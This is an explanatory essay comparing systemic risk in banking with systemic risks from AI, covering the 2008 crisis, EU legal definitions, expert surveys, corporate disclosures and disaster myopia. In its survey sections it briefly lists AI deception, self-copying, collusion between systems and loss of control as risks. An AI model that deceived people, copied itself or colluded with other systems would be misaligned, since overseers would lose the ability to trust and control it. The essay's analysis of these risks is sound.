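# Why the systemic risks of AI are neglected in favour of short-term benefits: a comparison with finance

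## What systemic risk means and why AI is compared with finance

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one part, fails or is seriously impaired. Economists developed the idea for banking, where trouble at one institution can quickly spread to the rest, and European lawmakers wrote it into the rules for financial supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers and legislators have since applied the term to artificial intelligence. Some of them complain that the companies and governments that build, use and regulate AI focus on its near-term benefits and neglect the harms that arise from many systems and firms together. They point to finance as a field that has faced this problem before. The two fields mean surprisingly different things by "systemic", which partly determines how much people working on AI can learn from finance.

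### Systemic risk in banking

In *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave one of the standard definitions of systemic risk, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The sign of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts do badly at once. They also found that economists used the term in three different senses.

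One form of systemic risk is a macroshock, such as a deep recession, that hits most of an economy at the same time. Another is a chain reaction. Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B. If the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer), B defaults on Bank C, and the defaults continue until the loss reaches a bank with enough capital to absorb it. Only Bank A needs to have been exposed to the original problem. A third form is a common shock, in which the banks need not owe each other anything. When one bank fails, people with money in the others wonder which of them hold similar assets. Finding out takes time and money, so they withdraw first and work out which banks are sound later. Meanwhile, banks that have to sell assets to meet the withdrawals push prices down for everyone.

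The collapse of Caldwell and Company in November 1930 involved both a chain of failures and a panic. Caldwell, based in Nashville, was the largest financial holding company in the American South. Its leaders had lost heavily on securities and drained cash from the firms they controlled to cover the losses. Richardson's *Banking Panics of 1930-31* describes how the trouble spread. A Caldwell subsidiary, the Bank of Tennessee, closed on November 7, and affiliates in Knoxville and Louisville failed within ten days. Small banks kept most of their reserves as deposits in larger "correspondent" banks, so these failures cut scores of them off from their own cash and forced them to suspend operations. Depositors in those towns then ran on other banks. Within a few weeks hundreds of banks had suspended operations, and most never reopened.

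Researchers disagree about how often sound banks fail this way. Kaufman and Scott thought it almost never happened, at least in the United States. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. Yet congressional staff calculated that even a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, would have made only 27 of them insolvent. Kaufman and Scott argued that banks fail together because they hold the same bad assets. Richardson (2006), using Federal Reserve records of why each bank suspended between 1929 and 1933, concluded that contagion through correspondent networks and runs did spread the first panics, and that insolvency became the main threat only later, as asset values fell. The two findings are partly compatible, since a bank can suspend for lack of cash without being insolvent. But the disagreement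 affects whether a supervisor should focus on the links between firms or on what the firms have in common.

Bank A's owners do not have to pay for the ruin of Bank C. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Kaufman and Scott believed that the market had largely solved this problem, because banks that lend to each other watch their counterparties, demand collateral and cap their exposures. They were less confident about tail risk, the risk of a rare but very large loss. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such losses are or how much capital would cover them. In most countries, they wrote, banks "do not even need to try" to prepare for a once-in-a-century event, because government guarantees have relieved them of pressure from depositors.

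### The crisis of 2008

Five years after that article, the market's own precautions failed on a large scale. Banks had traditionally kept a mortgage until the borrower repaid it. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007-2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) traces the crisis to American banks' move away from this model. In the years before the crisis, they pooled their loans, cut each pool into slices and sold the slices to investors as securities. Holders of the bottom slice took the first losses, which made the top slices look very safe, and rating agencies (firms that grade how likely a debtor is to pay) gave many of the top slices their highest grade. In principle this moved risk to whoever could best bear it, but according to Brunnermeier, lending standards fell, credit expanded without precedent and house prices soared.

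Much of the money behind these securities was short-term. Banks set up off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought long-lived assets and funded them with debt that came due within months or even days. This worked as long as lenders kept renewing the debt. Brunnermeier puts this maturity mismatch high on his list of causes in his lecture slides, *Deciphering the 2007-0? Liquidity and Credit Crunch*.

House prices began to fall and missed mortgage payments began to rise in 2006, according to *Explaining the Credit Crunch* (2009), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Brunnermeier's work. Few outsiders could tell which firms held the bad slices. From August 2007 lenders stopped renewing the short-term paper, which amounted to a run on the vehicles and the banks behind them, much like the common shock that Kaufman and Scott had described. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers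 went bankrupt, and investors pulled their savings out of money market funds, which many had treated as equivalent to cash. The US government expanded deposit insurance, guaranteed the money market funds and created the Troubled Asset Relief Program to support the banks, while the Federal Reserve lent and bought assets on an unprecedented scale. From October governments coordinated the rescue internationally.

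The financial crisis, the worst since the Great Depression, was systemic because losses in one part of the mortgage market were amplified. Banks wrote off several hundred billion dollars in bad loans, a sum that Brunnermeier calls relatively modest beside the $8 trillion that American shareholders lost between October 2007 and October 2008. The two figures measure different things, though, and share prices also fell because investors expected a recession.

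Before the crisis, supervisors had focused too closely on individual firms. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, were among those who pointed out that American regulation was "institution specific", according to a publication released soon afterwards by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Each regulator was responsible for the soundness of individual firms, an approach known as microprudential supervision. Macroprudential supervision, which the crisis made popular, covers the stability of the financial system as a whole, including dangers that no single firm's books would reveal.

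Europe gave the macroprudential task to a new body, the European Systemic Risk Board. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which established the board, was revised in 2019 and now defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy of the Union or of a member state, and for the working of the internal market. Every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. The definition doesn't specify how the disruption starts or spreads, but it does identify the system at risk and the losses that count, which fall mostly outside finance.

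None of this made the concept precise. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010), the economist John Taylor asked whether regulators could use the term to decide in advance which firms were dangerous, and judged it as "vague and amorphous" as Kaufman and Scott had found it. Anyone who applies the term to AI is therefore borrowing a concept that is still imprecise.

### Systemic risk in AI

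*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) stays closest to the financial tradition. It draws four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is the scale and scope of the harm, which must reach large parts of a system. The second is collective harm, meaning damage to an institution or a social function that exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer. The third is potential irreversibility. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts of the system are connected in ways that let a failure cascade and make its course hard to predict.

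They argue that such harm can arise from one model that hundreds of applications rely on, or from several models that fail together because their makers trained them on similar data. It can also arise when a platform amplifies what a model produces, or when a court, a police force or a bank builds a model into its decisions. A chatbot that invents an accusation against one man does him serious but not systemic harm. The harm would be systemic if fabricated claims became so common that people stopped trusting their sources of information.

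The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, defines systemic risk differently. Article 3(65) describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can perform many kinds of task. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society at large. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer to the products that others build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so in practice the legal term applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk have extra duties.

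Hacker and colleagues argue that the words "specific to" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk are a conceptual error. Finance researchers have spent decades studying how institutions interact, whereas the Act locates the risk in the properties of a single component. As Hacker and colleagues read the Act, even a severe danger does not count if it is equally great in old and new models. For example, newer language models make fewer factual errors, so the problem is hardly specific to the most advanced systems. It could fall under the definition only on the narrow argument that a capable model's falsehoods may be more convincing. A model can even lose its systemic status because a competitor has released a better one, though its own risks and users have not changed.

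Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the Act's wording and ended up with something much wider. They searched three academic databases, found 1,781 documents, and after removing duplicates and screening the rest kept 86. From these they listed 13 categories of risk:

- loss of control over AI systems, threats to national and international security, and more destructive warfare;
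- damage to democracy, to fundamental rights and to the information people rely on, and discrimination on a large scale;
- economic disruption, including unemployment and financial instability, and the concentration of power;
- environmental damage and harm to animals or to AI systems that might be able to suffer;
- failures of governance, and irreversible change in social life generally.

The list records what academics have written about. Uuk and colleagues took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, they worked from a rapid first reading, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. The list therefore shows how broadly the term is used but does not measure the size of the danger. They also acknowledge that their usage departs from finance, where the term usually describes the collapse of an entire financial system through interconnected failures. The risks in their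 taxonomy mostly build up gradually and have no single source, so they resemble climate change and other externalities more than a bank run.

These definitions differ on ordinary cases. Suppose that many funds use similar, unremarkable trading models, and all sell at once and break a market. The European Systemic Risk Board would consider this a clear systemic event, but it would fall outside Article 3(65) because it does not depend on the capabilities of frontier AI. Or suppose that automation slowly pushes a generation of clerks out of work while every bank and computer network keeps running. Uuk and colleagues have a category for that, but Kaufman and Scott would see no breakdown of a system.

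### The claim that AI's systemic risks are neglected

The complaint that AI's systemic risks are neglected grew out of another way of classifying the dangers of AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted these dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person employs it unethically. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm and to the individual who took it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structure, meaning the environment and incentives that AI shapes and that in turn shape decisions about AI.

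They suggest telling these apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, the accident or misuse view is enough. In many situations, though, the level of risk would have stayed about the same, and then it makes more sense to ask how the situation became so dangerous than what triggered the harm. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, which worked as their builders intended, but whose interlocking timetables pressed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much this contributed to the First World War.

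The better example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. It also shows that the categories can overlap, which matters when counting how much work goes into each.

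Later the same year, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019), a short paper from the London company Cervest, used this distinction to argue that most writing on AI ethics "largely neglects systemic risks". It defines these as risks that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use. Most writing, it argues, takes an "agency" approach, which looks for someone to hold accountable and asks for better design or stricter rules. The paper cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a firm used Facebook data for targeted political advertising. Regulators and the public concentrated on the illegal sharing of the data, and the wider practice of political micro-targeting with AI went on.

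Their explanation for the neglect has three parts and takes up two sentences:

1. The benefits of AI are obvious and its systemic harms are opaque, so the benefits win.
2. The harms are long-term, and neither companies nor politicians look that far ahead.
3. Responsibility is so widely distributed that regulation is hard to write and hard to enforce.

This is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. It does not measure how much attention systemic risks receive, or give a case in which a firm or ministry weighed a visible benefit against an obscure harm and chose wrongly. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues hedge the first point with "arguably". They cite an essay on climate change by Henry Paulson, US Treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis, for short-termism, and an article about the duties of medical journal editors for distributed responsibility. Their one extended example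 is hypothetical. An AI service forecasts that maize yields in a major growing region will fall by 20% within five years. Growers hoard, prices jump and people far away go hungry, although the forecast was accurate and nobody abused it. The example illustrates structural harm well but does not show whether anyone neglects such harm.

Uuk and colleagues found ideas related to the 2019 explanation in the later literature. Their list of 50 sources of systemic risk includes the difficulty of perceiving and measuring harm, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many actors are involved, and development that outpaces regulation. However, repetition in the literature is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

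People can also misunderstand each other because definitions of systemic risk differ on whether to include misuse. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues exclude it. The AI Act's recitals count intentional misuse as a systemic risk, along with help in making chemical or biological weapons and in attacking computer systems. A government that spends heavily on keeping terrorists from using AI is therefore working on systemic risk in the Act's sense, but may be neglecting it altogether in the 2019 paper's sense.

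Finance appears in that paper twice, once alongside medical research and once alongside nuclear weapons. Each time, half a sentence says that lessons "should" or "can" be drawn from it, without saying what they are. A better reason for the comparison is that finance has already had a disaster. Bank failures are documented with dates, balance sheets and loss figures, and economists have spent years arguing over who knew what beforehand and who was financially rewarded for not knowing. Each part of the 2019 explanation can be checked against that record, which is not yet possible for AI. However, the record cannot establish that people disregard the systemic risks of AI, and this has to be determined before asking why they do.

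## How much attention AI's systemic risks receive

People neglect a risk when they give it less attention, money or measurement than its expected harm warrants. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next decade that a failure involving many AI systems will cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth up to $1 billion. People would be neglecting the risk if the programme cost $500 million and nobody funded it.

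Nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence for most of AI's systemic risks. The right amount of spending also depends on whether spending helps, and a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce may justify little beyond research into measuring it. A small budget or a low number of papers therefore doesn't by itself show that a risk is neglected. Paper counts show how researchers divide their attention among risks, but this is informative only with an independent estimate of which risks are worst.

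The nearest thing to such an estimate is a survey of opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or an AI system's ability to copy itself;
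- competitive dynamics, meaning a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- the concentration of power in whoever controls advanced AI;
- false information.

The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even then, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, all of which build up gradually, and no single party is responsible for them.

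These ratings are a weak measure, partly because people who study AI risk for a living may rate it higher than others would. The threshold for "catastrophic" was also fairly low by the standards of finance. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compares the ratings with what companies disclose, reports that a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify. Banks wrote off several times that sum in the 2008 crisis.

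### Guidelines, risk lists and research papers

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 sets of ethics guidelines for AI. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80% of them, while few mentioned the hidden social and ecological harms of AI systems. Hagendorff observed that the common topics were those that engineers could express mathematically and address with a technical fix. The guidelines predate today's general-purpose models, so the count is out of date, but his explanation may still apply.

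*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most thorough recent count of AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 24 types. Only 7% of the frameworks, or about five, include multi-agent risks, while more than 75% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, and include collusion and cascading failures. They are the closest match in the database to contagion between banks.

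The gap between 7% and 75% looks bigger than it is, because the two figures count different things. Multi-agent risk is one of the 24 types, whereas socioeconomic and environmental harm is a group of six, and a framework counts towards the 75% if it mentions any one of them. The average framework covers eight types. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so the 7% would not reflect a specialist literature on interacting trading algorithms. They did not try to capture how likely or severe the risks are. Still, three quarters of the frameworks include some structural harm, so it is hard to maintain that people who write about AI risk ignore it, though most of the frameworks leave out the interaction between systems.

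The claim that AI researchers ignore safety is out of date, because safety's share of papers at leading conferences has grown quickly. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported a Georgetown University estimate that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. The two estimates don't form a single trend, since the Georgetown researchers drew on a far wider set of publications.

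It is much less clear whether this growth has increased attention to systemic risk. Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A study of what happens when fifty banks buy the same credit model could easily fall outside that definition. Much of the safety research also falls outside the 2019 definition of systemic risk, which excludes accidents and misuse. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, which are convenient for testing a model but poorly suited to studying a labour market. Looking at computer science conferences also misses most work by economists and lawyers, who mostly publish elsewhere.

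### What large companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues instead studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from each company. A language model coded the relevant passages against the 24 risks in the MIT database, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

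By this generous standard, 32% of the top 100 and an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk. The table shows selected results for the top 100 and marks the five risks the experts considered most severe.

| Risk | Companies acknowledging it | Among experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | |
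| Loss of privacy | 26% | |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between a risk's severity and companies' acknowledgement of it. The estimate was −0.16, on a scale where 1 means that companies ranked the risks exactly as the experts did and −1 means that they ranked them in reverse. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with a modest relationship in either direction. The gaps for individual risks are stronger evidence of a mismatch. The experts held companies that deploy AI more responsible for multi-agent risks than for any other risk, but only one of the 96 deployers in the top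 100 mentioned them.

Companies do respond to risks that threaten their own business. In sectors that experts judged extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity, 67% of companies acknowledged this risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research on disclosure, which found that companies report what affects their own finances and leave out costs to markets, institutions and the public.

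This is decent evidence of neglect in corporate reporting, but weaker evidence of neglect inside companies, because a firm can manage a risk it never mentions, or mention one and do nothing about it. Some omissions are also predictable, since few companies would want to warn shareholders or competition lawyers that they might become too powerful. The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose views on a race between developers would matter most, because they were not publicly listed.

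### Spending

Spending on AI is much easier to count than spending on work to address its risks. In April 2026, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put that year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at up to $725 billion. The plans that LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) listed after the third quarter add up to about $745 billion. Bank of America expects spending by the largest data-centre operators to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027.

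Safety researchers often compare sums like these with their own budgets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a scientific meeting in May 2026, notes that revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400% in a year. The Singaporean organisers wanted governments and companies to invest enough for safety research to keep pace with capabilities.

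A ratio of capital spending to safety spending would mean little, though. Capital spending buys buildings and chips, while much of the cost of safety research is salaries, and some of that research runs on the same chips. A total for safety would also include work on risks that are not systemic, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The $725 billion does show that money is available. A thousandth of it would pay the salaries of several thousand researchers for a year. It is harder to determine whether they would reduce the expected harm by more than they cost, and the size of the data-centre budget does not help answer that question.

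### What financial authorities measure

Finance is one of the few industries where authorities have asked firms directly about AI's benefits and risks. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed almost 120 British financial firms, three quarters of which already used AI. The firms rated AI's current benefits and risks, and those they expected in three years. On average they expected the benefits to grow by 21% and the risks by 9%.

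This is roughly what the 2019 explanation for neglect would predict, with the benefits seeming larger than the risks. It doesn't prove that the firms were mistaken, because the benefits may grow faster, and a rating on a scale doesn't measure losses in pounds. When the authorities asked about systemic risks, firms rated cybersecurity as the greatest and expected dependence on critical outside suppliers to grow most. But four of the five risks they rated highest overall concerned data, such as its privacy and quality, and these are risks that a firm can largely deal with by itself. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they were using.

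The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the world's major economies, reported in October 2025 that its members were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked data and common definitions, so they struggled to compare firms or to judge how heavily the financial system depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. The FSB identified the main vulnerabilities, including reliance on the same suppliers, markets that move together, and cyberattacks, but its members could not say how large these were.

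This gap in measurement is the easiest form of neglect to demonstrate, because doing so does not require knowing the expected harm. Lenders in 2007 had the same problem with mortgage securities.

### The rise in official concern

Official concern about AI rose sharply in 2026. The clearest sign is a survey that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes twice a year in its Financial Stability Report. The share of respondents who cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system rose from 30% in autumn 2025 to 50% in spring 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*. In the November 2026 report it reached 87%, and AI was now the most commonly cited concern, according to Schroeder's (2026) Reuters article *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*.

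Only 23 people responded, so 87% means 20 people. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gather these views as part of their market intelligence, and the result is not a poll of the financial industry. Still, a rise from half of respondents to nearly all of them is hard to attribute to chance, provided that the bank asked similar people each time.

According to the report, they were worried because companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing by October 2026, five times as much as in all of 2023. This borrowing made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

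Much of the exposure doesn't appear as debt. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the Fed report's figures for seven large technology companies. They had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, but more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly another $1 trillion in leases that had yet to begin. Some of the arrangements are circular, with a chipmaker investing in a small AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the small company doesn't find customers, it can't pay. The Fed thought the largest technology companies might then absorb the losses and protect everyone else, but that their exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest. The biggest American banks had close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and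 utilities.

Large obligations sit off the balance sheet, as they did before 2008, but leases and long-term contracts are less prone to a run than the short-term debt of that time. The Fed instead drew a comparison with the broadband boom of the late 1990s.

Financial authorities are not ignoring AI. Other officials who addressed it during the year include the FSB's chair, in an August letter, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, in a speech on AI and systemic risk. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board has written a report on the subject, and British MPs have been in dispute with the Bank of England over it.

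### Visible risks and slow ones

Most of the new concern is about things investors can already see. According to Schroeder, the Fed's respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would cause a broad market fall. Between spring and autumn, the share worried about cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43%, and the share worried about a fall in risky assets rose from 35% to 52%. A collapse in data-centre debt would be systemic financially, but it would depend very little on what AI does in the world, and debt for railways or fibre-optic cables could produce the same crash. The Fed did warn of one danger from the technology itself, that traders using similar models might all buy or sell at once.

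*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, best represents the slow end of the range. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, through steps that could each be legal, profitable and even popular. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people and less reason to serve their interests. Voters and consumers might try to resist, but companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a state that no longer depends on taxing wages has less need to listen to objections.

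The argument is coherent but hard to test. People might keep control through ownership, voting and the law even if nobody needs their labour, and AI could help them use those powers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control but not how likely that is, so nobody can say how much attention would be proportionate. Very few large companies acknowledge anything like this risk. In Saeri and colleagues' sample, 4% of the top 100 companies mentioned loss of human agency, 3% mentioned inequality and unemployment, and none mentioned the concentration of power. The Fed's survey doesn't help here, because people asked about financial stability are unlikely to bring up the future of human influence.

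Whether a harm would hurt the company itself may explain the pattern better than how slowly the harm develops. Discrimination harms customers and job applicants more than the company responsible, but it can lead to lawsuits, and it tops the companies' list. The devaluation of human creativity is fairly slow, yet a quarter of the top 100 acknowledge it, most often where it threatens their own sector. Unemployment would be highly visible, but hardly any of them mention it. The table has only 24 broad categories, so this is an interpretation rather than a finding.

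### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Some critics complain instead that AI safety gets too much attention. Silva argues that the safety movement has drawn politicians and funders away from people whom AI is harming now, particularly Black people. For example, she cites a remark by Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

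Silva also reports that safety papers have overtaken ethics papers at the ten conferences. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities by name. Frontier developers' published safety frameworks show a similar bias. They require developers to add safeguards when risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control reach set thresholds, but most have no threshold for discrimination. Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

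The contrast between 11% and 78% partly reflects how the papers were sorted. Each paper could belong to only one class, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a paper about such harms would tend to be classed as ethics. This weakens the finding about race less, because a paper on aligning language models could still have examined whether the method works equally well for Black users.

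None of this demonstrates displacement, meaning that there would have been more work on present harms if safety research had grown less. Among the 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), 44.6% used only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. The two fields are about the same size in that sample and mostly separate, which is what one would expect whether or not they compete for money.

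Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the displacement claim directly among the general public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They registered their predictions in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

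The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a limited amount of worry, although the experiments measured only what people said soon after reading a few headlines. The finding doesn't settle the dispute over money and staff. A ministry with ten people working on AI can't assign all ten to both biological weapons and discrimination in hiring at the same time, and the experiments did not examine such choices.

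## How rare losses drop out of judgement and risk measures

A banker or an AI developer who sincerely wants to avoid a disaster may still prepare too little for it because they underestimate how likely it is. The 2019 paper that contrasted AI's obvious benefits with its opaque harms did not explain how a serious danger becomes hard to see. Economists who study banking crises have an explanation, and they can compare it with what bankers wrote and bought before the 2008 crisis.

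### Disaster myopia

In August 1982 a debt crisis broke out among countries that had borrowed heavily from foreign banks. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their shareholders' equity to five troubled countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia), and three had lent more than twice their equity. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) proposes that experienced lenders let this happen because of disaster myopia, a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of very infrequent and potentially very damaging shocks.

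If a plain floods once in 25 years on average, and the land and climate stay the same, a few centuries of records will give a good estimate of how often it floods. Economies usually change too much between crises for this to work, so bankers have to guess how likely a crisis is. Guttentag and Herring used research in psychology to work out how they make these guesses.

People judge how likely something is by how easily they can bring an example to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A banker who went through a wave of defaults two years ago can easily picture another one. After fifteen quiet years the memory has faded, and the danger feels more remote even if nothing has reduced it.

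Managers have limited attention, so once a probability seems low enough they treat it as zero, which is called the threshold heuristic. The perceived risk shrinks for a while, and then managers leave it out of their calculations and hold no reserve against it. Guttentag and Herring cite a field survey of 3,000 households in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, whose insurance decisions showed signs of both heuristics. In banking, exposure grows and reserves shrink for as long as the calm lasts. If most banks behave this way, the whole system becomes more fragile.

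Competition can take decades to correct this kind of mistake. Suppose a shock comes once in 50 years on average and destroys half the value of a loan. A prudent bank would have to charge an extra percentage point a year to cover it. A competitor that ignores the risk can undercut the prudent bank every year, and has about a two in three chance of going 20 years without a shock. By then the prudent bank may have gone out of business. Bankers also have little reason to investigate the danger if they expect to get out in time or to receive government help, and managers whose pay depends on this year's results have even less reason to.

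Guttentag and Herring acknowledged a weakness in their theory. Nobody knows the true probability of such a shock, so nobody can prove that a bank underestimated it, even after the shock has happened. They compared disaster myopia to a disease that doctors recognise by its symptoms before they know its cause. One symptom is that a bank lacks information about its own exposure.

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tried to test the theory on 7,360 banks in 151 countries between 2002 and 2009. They measured risk-taking by comparing each bank's liquid assets with its longer-term liabilities. Risk-taking rose from the middle of the decade until 2007 and fell in the next two years, which they interpreted as disaster myopia. The timing fits that interpretation, but a bank that saw the danger and counted on a rescue could have produced the same figures, because balance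 sheets don't record what banks believed.

### Securities that only seem safe

Disaster myopia explains why banks don't prepare for a shock, but not why they create new products that are exposed to it. *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) presents a model of why they do.

In the model, a bank owns a risky asset, such as a pool of mortgages. The pool's payoff depends on whether the economy grows, has a mild downturn or falls into recession. Growth is the most likely outcome and recession the least likely. Investors badly want safe securities and value anything else at the worst payoff they can think of. There aren't enough government bonds to meet this demand, so the bank can make money by selling claims on its pool that look safe.

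In an invented example, the pool pays 150 in growth, 100 in a downturn and 60 in a recession, with probabilities of 89%, 6% and 5%. A bank that considers all three states can promise investors a total of 60, because the pool pays at least that much in every state. These claims really are safe, and no one is worse off.

Now suppose the bank and its investors consider only the two most likely states. The worst payoff seems to be 100, so the bank promises 100. Its claims actually pay 100 with probability 95% and 60 with probability 5%. They are worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98 on average, but the bank sells them as a safe 100.

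The main problem, more than the overcharge of 2, is that the bank has promised 100 to the investors least willing to bear a loss, when it can guarantee only 60. Then bad news, perhaps the failure of another bank, raises the probability of a recession from 5% to just over 6%. Recession is now slightly more likely than a downturn, so investors now think of it. The average value of the claims falls only from 98 to about 97.6, but investors realise that they might get only 60. Because they wanted something safe, they all try to sell the claims and buy government bonds. Banks would willingly buy the claims back for well over 60, but if they don't have enough cash to buy back everything they sold, the price can fall by roughly 40%.

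The crash in this model happens because banks issued too many of the claims to begin with. It doesn't require borrowed money, which most accounts of 2008 use to explain why moderate losses did so much damage. Gennaioli and colleagues also work through a version in which people consider all three states. Banks then issue fewer claims and bad news doesn't affect the price of the safe ones, so the neglect must be causing the crash. The investors' extreme dislike of risk makes the result stronger, but milder preferences give similar results.

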